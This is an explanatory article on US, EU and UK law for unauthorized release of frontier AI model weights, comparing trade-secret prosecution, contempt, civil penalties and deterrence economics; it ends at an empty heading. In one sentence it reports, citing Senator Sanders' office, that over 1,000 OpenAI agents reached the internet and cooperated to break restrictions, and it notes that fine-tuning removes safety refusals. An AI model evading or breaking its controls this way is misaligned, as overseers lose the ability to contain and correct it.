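# Criminal versus civil sanctions for unauthorized release of frontier AI weights

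## How the law can punish the release of model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. Some legislators and AI safety advocates fear that people could use the most capable models to cause harm, and they want the law to forbid the release of certain weights. Legislators who pass such a law must also decide what should happen to a person who releases the weights anyway.

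Most AI laws now in force rely on civil penalties, which are owed to the state for breaking a rule and involve no criminal conviction. Some proposals include prison, such as the bill described in TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026), which would allow sentences of up to 20 years for developers of superintelligent AI. These laws and proposals usually cover "frontier" models, which statutes define by a threshold, often 10^26 computing operations in training. Most of the proposals come from the United States, where the choice between a civil and a criminal sanction changes who brings the case, how much they must prove and whose money is at stake.

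### What the file allows, and why nobody can recall it

A model's weights determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, lists what users can do once the public can download the weights. They can train the model further on their own data (fine-tuning), compress it, or merge it with another model, all of which take far less money and skill than training a new model. They can run it on their own or rented computers, where the developer cannot see what they do, and they can pass the weights on to others.

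Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own machines can use filters to catch dangerous requests, and it can cut off a customer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person with the file can easily disable such filters. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are a little harder to remove. Researchers have tried to make them resist tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse those techniques too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, and is concerned with highly motivated malicious actors.

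Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show how a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. A website such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded. Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

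Data-center hosting and watermarks help a little with enforcement after a release. People tend to run the largest and most heavily used models in commercial data centers, which NTIA officials thought mattered to whether takedown requests would work. Watermarks, one of the tracing methods in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), are meant to let investigators recognize a copy even after someone has modified it. They may help prove where a file came from, but they can't bring it back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats release as irreversible and emphasizes what developers do beforehand.

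No court order can undo the publication of model weights. The law can prevent a release or deter people from attempting one, but afterwards it can only punish those responsible or order one party to pay another.

### Without the owner's consent, or without the state's permission

People use "unauthorized release" for two different wrongs, and the law treats them very differently.

Someone may release model weights against the wishes of their owner, usually the company that trained the model. An insider, such as an engineer at the company, may copy the file and post it. An outsider may break in and steal it. A licensed recipient, such as a university group that received the file under a contract, may pass it on. A release by an insider or a licensed recipient is a leak. US law already covers much of this conduct because unpublished weights will ordinarily be a trade secret, meaning valuable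 information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

*Remedies Available to Companies Harmed by Industrial Espionage*, by Wagner, Jennings and colleagues, describes two federal remedies for trade secret theft: criminal prosecution and a civil suit. Section 1832 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner, and since 2016 the owner has also been able to sue for misappropriation in federal court. An individual faces up to ten years in prison. An organization faces a fine of up to $5 million, twice the gain or loss, or three times the value of the secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. Courts may punish an attempt or a conspiracy just as severely. The economic benefit requirement makes it harder to prosecute an idealist who gives the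 weights away and earns nothing, though a prosecutor could argue that the people who download them benefit.

The other wrong is releasing weights without a permission that the state requires, and the owner is usually the one who does it. A company that publishes its own weights does not steal them or breach a confidence, so trade-secret law does not apply, however dangerous the model. Publication is unlawful only if a statute or regulation makes it so. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists forms such a rule could take, including a ban on wide distribution, mandatory staged release, and official review before release. In 2024 the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. In October 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) was still discussing how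 lawmakers should design a licensing regime.

The government can sometimes use existing powers to require a license at short notice. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The directive concerned models that Anthropic ran for its customers, not published weights. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule controlled certain closed weights but left out published ones, an exclusion that *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes.

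It is harder to say which laws apply to re-uploaders, who repost a file that is already public, perhaps after the original host has taken it down. A file that anyone can download is difficult to call a secret, and a re-uploader who never dealt with the owner has broken no promise. If the file came with license terms that limit redistribution, the owner may be able to sue on those terms, though NTIA noted that they can be hard to enforce. Whether a permission rule would cover re-uploaders depends on how its drafters define release.

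### Damages, penalties and prosecution

A single upload of model weights can expose a person to several kinds of legal case at once. These cases differ under US law as follows, though insurance rules vary considerably by state.

| Sanction | Who brings the case | What they must prove, and how firmly | Must harm come first? | Can an employer or insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tort damages | The person who suffered the loss | A wrong that caused the loss; more likely than not | Yes | Often for carelessness, seldom for deliberate harm |
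| Civil penalty | An agency or attorney general | A breach of the rule; usually more likely than not | No | An employer often can; insurance varies |
| Criminal fine or prison | A prosecutor | Every element, usually including state of mind; beyond reasonable doubt | Usually not | A fine sometimes; prison never |
| Injunction | The government or a threatened party | Usually a likely violation and harm that money cannot repair; a judge decides | No | There is nothing to pay unless someone disobeys |
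| Civil contempt | Usually the party that won the order | Disobedience of a clear order; usually clear and convincing evidence | No | A fine perhaps; jail never |
| Criminal contempt | A prosecutor, on the court's behalf | Willful disobedience; beyond reasonable doubt | No | A fine perhaps; jail never |

The Supreme Court listed three standards of proof in *California ex rel. Cooper v. Mitchell Brothers' Santa Ana Theater*: a preponderance of the evidence in most civil cases, clear and convincing evidence in a limited number of others, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal cases. If two engineers had access to the weights file on the night it was leaked, and one of them had just installed BitTorrent, that evidence might persuade a civil jury that this engineer was responsible, but it would probably not be enough to convict.

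A stranger who sues after an attack that used leaked weights would typically have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the loss. Causation is the weak point, because somebody else carried out the attack, perhaps with a modified copy, and the defendant will argue that the attacker could have used a different model. The owner of stolen weights has an easier claim. The U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings* lets a court award the owner's actual loss plus any unjust gain not counted in that loss, or else a reasonable royalty. For willful and malicious misappropriation, the court can add up to twice that amount. A finding of $100 million in losses could therefore become a judgment for $300 million, which few engineers could pay.

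Whether anyone else would pay depends on how the weights got out. Employers are liable for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of the job, and a company's liability insurance may cover carelessness such as poor security around the file. If the leak is deliberate, however, the employer is a victim, the leak will usually fall outside the job, and liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended.

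A civil penalty does not require a victim. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), a case about a $300,000 penalty for securities fraud, the U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that such penalties are meant to punish and deter, and that the agency had no duty to pass the money on to victims. The amount depended on culpability and deterrence, "not the size of the harm", as quoted in the law firm Proskauer's *Supreme Court Bars SEC Administrative Proceedings for Civil Penalties*. Because the penalty was punitive and the claim resembled old common-law fraud, the defendants had a right to a jury, and the agency could not impose the penalty through its in-house judges.

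The Court limited that ruling on June 4, 2026. It allowed the Federal Communications Commission to keep issuing penalty orders, including one of about $57 million against AT&T, because nobody has to pay until the Justice Department wins a fresh jury trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) identifies this as a model for Congress, in which an agency may investigate and propose a penalty so long as the government must prove its case to a jury before it collects. A federal AI regulator would be safest following that model. It is less clear whether the regulator would strictly need a jury, since a duty to get permission before publishing weights has no obvious common-law precursor. State penalties largely avoid the question, because the Seventh Amendment, the source of this jury right, does not bind state courts.

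A company pays its own penalties and is often allowed to reimburse an employee's. Congress can forbid such reimbursement, as it did in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an anti-bribery law that bars companies from paying the fines it imposes on their officers and staff. Some states also refuse to enforce insurance policies that cover penalties.

In a prosecution the government usually has to prove the accused's state of mind (mens rea). For weights that might mean showing that the person knew what the file was, or knew that releasing it required permission. The accused can refuse to testify and, for a serious offense, can demand a jury. Prosecutors may have a case for attempt even if agents stop an engineer in the middle of an upload, before any harm occurs. A company can be convicted of a crime but cannot go to prison, so its punishment is chiefly a fine and the damage that follows from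 a criminal record. An employer can sometimes cover an individual's fine, but it cannot serve a prison sentence for them. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, lets a company cover the fine of an officer who acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful.

### How a civil order can end in jail

An injunction is a judge's order to do something or refrain from it. It suits an irreversible act better than damages do, because a judge can issue it while the act is only threatened. The U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section on trade secrets allows the Attorney General to seek an injunction, and in extraordinary circumstances a judge may order officers to seize property without warning the other side. The Code requires the seizure order to forbid copying the seized property. A seizure could stop a leak while the file is still on only one or two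 drives.

Some lawmakers and companies want to extend this kind of order to owners that publish their model weights. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) describes a draft bill that would let a judge halt a frontier model over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that also includes a power to block models.

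Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, and a judge can jail a person for it even in a civil case. If a former employee refuses a judge's order to hand over the drives that hold a model's weights, the judge can jail him until he complies. This is civil contempt, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeats the old image of a prisoner with "the keys of his prison in his own pocket". Because he can leave by obeying, he gets fewer protections than a criminal defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Versus Civil Contempt*, an archived manual for prosecutors, confirms that civil contempt requires neither a jury nor proof beyond reasonable doubt.

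The confinement can last for years. Justia's *The Contempt Power* describes a case in which defendants were sentenced to two years for refusing to testify before a grand jury. The Supreme Court held that the contempt was civil because they would be released if they agreed to testify. Martin Armstrong, a financial adviser, had spent six years in jail for civil contempt when a federal appeals court rejected one of his appeals.

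To jail someone for uploading model weights in defiance of an injunction, a court needs criminal rather than civil contempt, with proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for a term of more than six months, a jury. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an older rule that a fixed term for a "completed act of disobedience" is a criminal punishment. The upload is a completed act that cannot be undone. Beres explains in an *Indiana Law Journal* article that a judge must release a person from civil contempt once compliance is no longer possible.

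Announcing a fine in advance does not by itself make it civil. In *Bagwell*, a Virginia judge told a striking miners' union that he would fine it $100,000 for each violent breach of his order and $20,000 for each nonviolent one. The fines passed $64 million, and he made about $52 million of that payable to the state and two counties. The Supreme Court held that this $52 million was a criminal punishment that required a jury trial, because it compensated nobody and the union had no way to clear a fine once it was imposed. If a judge told an AI company that it would owe the Treasury $500 million for every forbidden release, that fine would probably face the same objection.

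After a leak, a court can still use civil contempt to compel the leaker to do what they still can. A judge can order them to surrender unpublished copies or take down a page they control, and can jail them or fine them daily until they comply.

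## What the proposals and laws would impose

US prosecutors and judges can already jail some people who leak model weights, through trade-secret law and contempt of court. The laws written specifically for frontier AI add only fines. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. None of the three makes it a crime to release weights. Prison terms specific to frontier AI have only been proposed. A US Senate bill of December 2024 would have imprisoned people who released a model after the government had forbidden it. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would imprison people who build or deploy superintelligent AI.

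Most people who proposed prison argued at length that advanced AI is dangerous but said little about why a fine would not be enough.

### The Gladstone plan and the Center for AI Policy's bills

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) proposed in *Defense in Depth* that Congress create an agency to license advanced AI and a "criminal and civil liability regime". The US State Department commissioned the plan from their company, Gladstone AI, but did not adopt its views. As the executive summary describes it, the liability regime mostly concerns harm that has already happened. It could determine who is responsible for damage that AI causes, and how much blame each company in the supply chain bears for an accident or an attack.

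In that summary, Harris and colleagues do not mention making it a crime to publish weights. But TIME reported in March 2024 that the full plan advised the government to urgently consider whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail time for violators.

Harris and colleagues base their case for strict rules on "breakout time", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matches the best one available. In their example, regulators would try to keep this at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions, though they expect regulators to choose their own thresholds. Publishing the weights defeats such a policy, because people who download a model have no need to train one. Harris and colleagues also note that advanced AI spreads especially easily when developers give open access to it, and they want a wide margin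 of safety because the worst outcomes would be irreversible. These are reasons to restrict release, but they do not show that prison would enforce the restriction better than a large fine.

The *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) is a model bill that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote for members of Congress to adopt in whole or in part. The Center tied it to the licensing and liability part of Gladstone's plan but did not endorse everything in the plan. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to get permits. It sets prison terms of six months to a year for misdemeanors and 10 to 25 years for felonies. It would also impose strict civil liability, so a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

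The Center for AI Policy revised its bill in April 2025. Under the new version, *Model Legislation* (2025), permits depend on audits by independent private firms. The Center's introduction lists civil liability reform and emergency powers but no prison terms. This omission is weak evidence that the Center had changed its mind about criminal penalties, because its introduction to the 2024 version did not mention prison either, although that bill contained felonies.

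### Ten years for defying a prohibition

The clearest criminal clause on release is in U.S. Senate bill S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Senator Mitt Romney introduced it on December 19, 2024, with four cosponsors. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, that people in the United States can use, and that are either general-purpose or designed for sensitive fields such as biology or hacking.

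Anyone who wanted to deploy such a model would first have to evaluate it using a test designed by a new Commerce Department office, and send the office the results. The definition of "deploy" includes "releasing an open source" model. The office could then open a review and would have 90 days to finish it. Its staff would compare the model with a baseline of what a person could do to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a model of this kind. If the developer had not reduced the risks enough, the head of the office could prohibit deployment. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

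Only a person who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison, for up to 10 years. Other breaches would bring a civil fine of up to $1 million a day. Executives could therefore go to prison if their company submitted a model, received a prohibition and published the weights anyway, but a company that published equally dangerous weights without ever contacting the office would only be fined.

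The bill also does not expressly require developers to wait for the review to finish. The Commerce Department could set timelines by regulation, which might solve the problem. Without such a regulation, a company could submit its results on Monday and publish the weights on Tuesday, and a prohibition three months later would come too late to keep people from getting them.

For companies, the criminal clause would add little to the civil one, because S. 5616 sets no criminal fine of its own. General federal sentencing law would let a judge fine a company up to $500,000 for a felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. The civil fine could exceed $500,000 on the first day. The criminal clause would therefore matter mostly to individuals, such as a founder who orders a release, because they could go to prison.

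It is unclear how the daily fine would apply to a single upload. If the breach lasts only for the day of the upload, a developer could owe at most $1 million. If it continues for as long as the file stays online, the maximum after a year is $365 million. The head of the office would issue the fine directly, but under the Supreme Court's recent rulings on agency penalties, the government might have to prove its case to a jury before it could collect.

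The bill would treat a leak differently from a release by the owner. Developers would have to follow federal security standards for protecting their weights, so a company that did not meet them could face the daily fine after a theft. The criminal clause would not ordinarily apply to an outside thief, because the bill defines deployment as something a developer does.

In the bill's findings, the sponsors warn that terrorists or hostile states could one day use advanced AI to cause widespread harm. They cite testimony at a September 2023 hearing that the government might lack the authority to respond. They also want the rules to leave room for new companies. They do not explain why they chose prison or a 10-year maximum.

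The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which also counted open-source release as deployment but relied on fines of at least $1 million a day. Hawley's 2025 bill on AI trade with China took its prison terms from export-control law.

### Twenty years in the Sanders–Casar bill

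The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

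*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of their bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, which could matter a great deal for published weights because anyone can modify them. The ban also covers systems with "precursor" abilities, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and changing their own functions.

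Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2024 Senate bill. Some models above that line are already public, including the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and whose weights it published in July 2024.

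Anyone who tried to violate or get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. Sanders and Casar mention no required state of mind in their summary, but they include attempts, which ordinarily require intent under criminal law.

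The bill forbids both developing and deploying superintelligent AI. Whether this covers releasing a model's weights depends on the meaning of "deploy", which the sponsors' summary does not define. Publishing the weights would be deployment in the ordinary sense of the word, and other bills define it that way. Someone who released such a model without having built it might therefore also be guilty.

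The consequences of releasing an advanced model that was not superintelligent are less clear. The pause is on development, so a company that had finished training before the pause began might argue that it could still publish the weights. Roll Call reports that once the department had written its rules, developers would need its final approval before public deployment. But the sponsors' summary attaches prison to "the pauses and prohibitions", and a release without approval may not fall under either.

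Sanders and Casar justify the bill partly by arguing that AI companies have not kept their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would halt or delay work if their models became too dangerous. It also describes an incident, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover, in which more than 1,000 of the company's agents found a way onto the internet and worked together to break its restrictions. Casar told reporters that no other industry operates on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

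The sponsors also justify the length of the sentence, describing 20 years as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. No other proposers discussed here justify a particular prison term. But the comparison is with building a weapon, so it gives less support for imprisoning someone who publishes a file that another company made.

A similar British bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI and create new criminal offenses, with penalties that could include large fines or imprisonment, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Its sponsor in Parliament, Alex Sobel, argued that no company, government or individual knows how to keep such a system under human control. Because the offenses support a ban on development, they would not necessarily apply to someone who only released a model.

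### Fines in California, New York and the European Union

California's legislature passed a civil ban on dangerous releases in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from making such a model public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

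An earlier version of SB 1047 carried possible criminal liability because developers would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Opponents warned that founders could go to jail over their safety paperwork. Wiener thought they had misrepresented the clause, since perjury requires a deliberate lie, but in August 2024 he replaced it with civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

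SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also requires a public report on each new frontier model by the time of deployment. The threshold for a frontier model is again 10^26 operations. A large developer that fails to meet these requirements or to report a serious incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which only the state attorney general can seek. The law does not ban dangerous releases, so a company that publishes its weights along with a proper report complies even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

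New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the deployment ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

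The European Union can impose far larger fines. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in sales could owe €1.5 billion.

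The AI Act treats offering a model for download as placing it on the market, so a developer that publishes weights has to follow the Act's rules. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine providers that refuse. Recalling published weights could do little beyond removing the provider's own copy.

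EU lawmakers explained their choice of fines only in general terms, saying that penalties under the Act must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Linking the maximum fine to sales makes it matter even to the largest companies. A fixed maximum of $1 million, as in California, would hardly matter to a company that spends billions on training, though the company might face penalties for several violations at once.

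### The FRONTIER Act and the 2026 drafts

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 22, 2026, would bring a version of California's approach into federal law. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise that threshold by regulation, but not lower it.

The bill would require a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new model or makes a "substantial modification" to an existing one. Substantial modifications include "releasing a model weight" if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Under this definition, a company that first sells access to a model over the internet and publishes its weights a year later would need to issue a second report, with the results of any new risk assessment. Sharing the weights with an outside group mainly so that it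 can evaluate the model would not count as deployment.

A developer that breaks these transparency rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that published weights 30 days before its report could owe up to $30 million. The penalty would stop growing once the report appeared, even though the weights would still be public, so it gives the company a reason to describe the risks but not to keep the weights private.

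The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who joined the federal scheme could also ask a court for an injunction to enforce the transparency rules. Large developers would need to keep a registration statement on file with the Commerce Department or pay $10,000 for each day without one. The government would not have to prove a state of mind for most of these breaches. However, the ban on false statements in a report applies only to a developer that knows the statement is inaccurate, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

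A leak would put duties on the company that lost the weights. The FRONTIER Act treats any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of them, as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. In California, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The federal bill's transparency penalties apply only to the developer, defined as an entity that trained a frontier model, and not to the employee or hacker who took the file.

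Two other 2026 drafts, Anthropic's and the Senate's, rely on court or agency orders to stop a dangerous model. As with an injunction under the FRONTIER Act, someone would have to know about the planned release in time to get the order, and a person who defied a court order could go to jail for contempt.

### The sanctions compared

The table covers the bills and laws whose sanctions are specific enough to compare, as they stood in early December 2026.

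| Measure | What it punishes | Training threshold | State of mind | Maximum sanction | Who can be punished | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Deploying a prohibited model, including by releasing weights | More than 10^26 | Knowing | 10 years in prison; for other breaches, $1 million a day | Developers, including individuals | Expired January 2025 |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Developing or deploying superintelligence; breaking the pause | 10^25 for the pause; ability for the ban | None given in the summary | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Individuals and companies | Proposed |
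| SB 1047 | Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, among other breaches | More than 10^26, and over $100 million | None for the penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Developers | Vetoed 2024 |
| SB 53 | Failing to publish, report or follow a safety framework | More than 10^26 | Usually none | $1 million per violation | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | In force |
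| RAISE Act, as amended | Similar failures | More than 10^26 | Usually none | $1 million, then $3 million | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Law; takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | More than 10^25 for the strictest rules | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Providers, including individuals | In force |
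| FRONTIER Act, transparency rules | Releasing weights or a new model without a required report, among other breaches | More than 10^26 | Usually none | $1 million per violation per day | Companies that trained a frontier model | Proposed |

### What an individual faces today

An engineer who posts a company's frontier model online would not owe a penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both laws penalize large developers. In the EU, an engineer who leaks an employer's file, or a stranger who reposts it, does not easily fit the definition of a provider, which is someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The definition does include individuals, and the maximum fine for one would be €15 million, since 3 percent of an ordinary person's income is far less. In the United States, the main criminal risk for a leaker still comes from older laws, such as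 those on trade secrets.

Some newer laws punish individuals for distributing AI, but liability depends on the AI's purpose. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The penalty is civil, up to $200,000 for a violation that the person cannot correct. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. The Act does not cover publishing the model that made the images.

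The British government went further in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025. The bill would make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. Someone could commit this offense by sharing the weights of a small model that cost little to train. The offense depends on what the tool was designed to do, so it needs no computing threshold. It would not cover someone who released a general-purpose frontier model that others then misused.

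## Why fines and damages may not deter: the judgment-proof problem

A court can order an engineer to pay $300 million for leaking a model, but it can collect only what she owns. Someone is judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay what a court could order. The main economic argument for prison is based on this limit. If the engineer expects to gain more from the leak than she could lose in court, no fine will deter her, however large.

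This argument builds on the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which treated offenders as people who weigh what they would gain from a crime against the punishment they risk. Real leakers may not calculate so carefully, but the theory can be used to work out when financial penalties could deter someone who does.

### When a fine is enough

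*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets out the theory that grew from Becker's essay. Suppose a person would gain b from a harmful act, and the authorities have a probability p of catching her and making her pay a fine f. Her expected sanction is p × f, and she commits the act if b is greater than that. If she would gain $1,000 and the authorities catch one offender in four, a $3,000 fine does not deter her, because its expected cost to her is only $750. A $5,000 fine does, because its expected cost is $1,250.

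To make offenders take full account of the harm they do, h, a court should set the fine at h/p, where p is the probability of catching them. Jeremy Bentham proposed this rule in 1789. If the harm is $10,000 and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should be $40,000. The expected fine then equals the harm, so people offend only when they gain more than others lose. Legislators who think nobody should release a certain model, whatever the benefit, can instead set the fine above b/p, where b is the offender's gain.

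In either case a court cannot take more than the person's assets, w, so a fine can deter only if p × w is at least as large as b. *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell 1985) bases much of its case for prison on this condition. The fine needed to deter rises with the offender's gain and with the chance of escape, so even someone fairly well off can be unable to pay it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who causes a $100,000 accident, for whom a judgment for the full amount is no worse than one for $30,000.

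Becker and his successors still preferred fines wherever fines would work. A fine moves money from the offender to the state and leaves society no poorer, while prison makes the offender suffer and costs the state money. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that a court should never use prison until it has set the fine as high as the offender can pay. Otherwise, it could raise the fine and shorten the sentence, which would deter just as well with less suffering and public spending. On this view, the purpose of prison is to add deterrence when the largest fine the offender can pay is not enough.

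Polinsky and Shavell think this helps to explain why the law imprisons thieves and robbers. The police rarely catch them, and most have little money. In the US figures they cite, about 14 percent of burglaries led to an arrest, and almost half of jail inmates had earned less than $600 in the month before their arrest. An engineer at an AI company is much richer than those inmates, but she may be able to sell the weights for much more than a burglar makes.

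### An engineer with $300,000

Suppose an engineer has assets of $300,000, and a buyer offers her $1 million for her employer's model weights. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that prosecutors will convict her. If a judge then fines her the full $300,000, her expected loss is $150,000, far less than the $1 million. Even if conviction were certain, the fine would not deter her, because she would still gain $700,000.

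Suppose she also faces prison, and a year in prison is as bad for her as losing $150,000. To deter her, the fine and the prison term together must be as bad as losing $2 million, since she has only a 50 percent chance of suffering them. The fine accounts for $300,000 of this, and the other $1.7 million requires about 11.3 years in prison. If the chance of conviction is only 10 percent, the total must reach $10 million, and she would need to face about 65 years. She might not live that long, so a longer sentence cannot make up for such a low chance of conviction.

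Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that the offender cannot use the gain to pay the fine. That would be true if investigators could not trace the buyer's payment. If they found the money, a court could seize the $1 million as well as her savings, and a shorter prison sentence would be enough to deter her.

| Chance of conviction | Prison needed if the court takes only her $300,000 | Prison needed if it also takes the $1 million |
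|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.7 years | None |
| 50% | 11.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 25% | 24.7 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 64.7 years | 58 years |

With a 50 percent chance of conviction, finding and confiscating the offender's profits deters as much as adding more than six years to the sentence. But a court can confiscate only monetary gains. It cannot take back what an engineer gains by publishing the weights because she believes everyone should have them.

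On these figures, if the court takes only her savings, the current ten-year maximum for trade-secret theft would deter this engineer only if she thought her chance of conviction was at least about 56 percent. The 20-year maximum in Sanders and Casar's bill would deter her if she put that chance at about 30 percent or more. Both estimates assume that she expects the maximum sentence, though she might well expect less.

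The calculation so far also treats every year in prison as equally bad. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people may care less about years that are far away, and that much of the shame of prison comes from having been there at all. Suppose the engineer counts each year as 5 percent less bad than the one before. With a 50 percent chance of conviction, deterring her takes a sentence of about 16 years rather than 11.3. If she counts each year as 10 percent less bad, even a life sentence is only as bad to her as ten years that each count as much as the first, or $1.5 million. Adding her savings and halving the total for the chance of conviction gives an expected loss of $900,000, so no sentence would deter her.

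If people think about prison in this way, catching more leakers will deter more effectively than threatening longer sentences. Raising the chance of conviction from 10 to 50 percent cuts the sentence needed in the simple example from 65 years to 11. A company could help by keeping good records of who copies its weights, and legislators could require this without creating a new crime.

### Two companies and a billion dollars of harm

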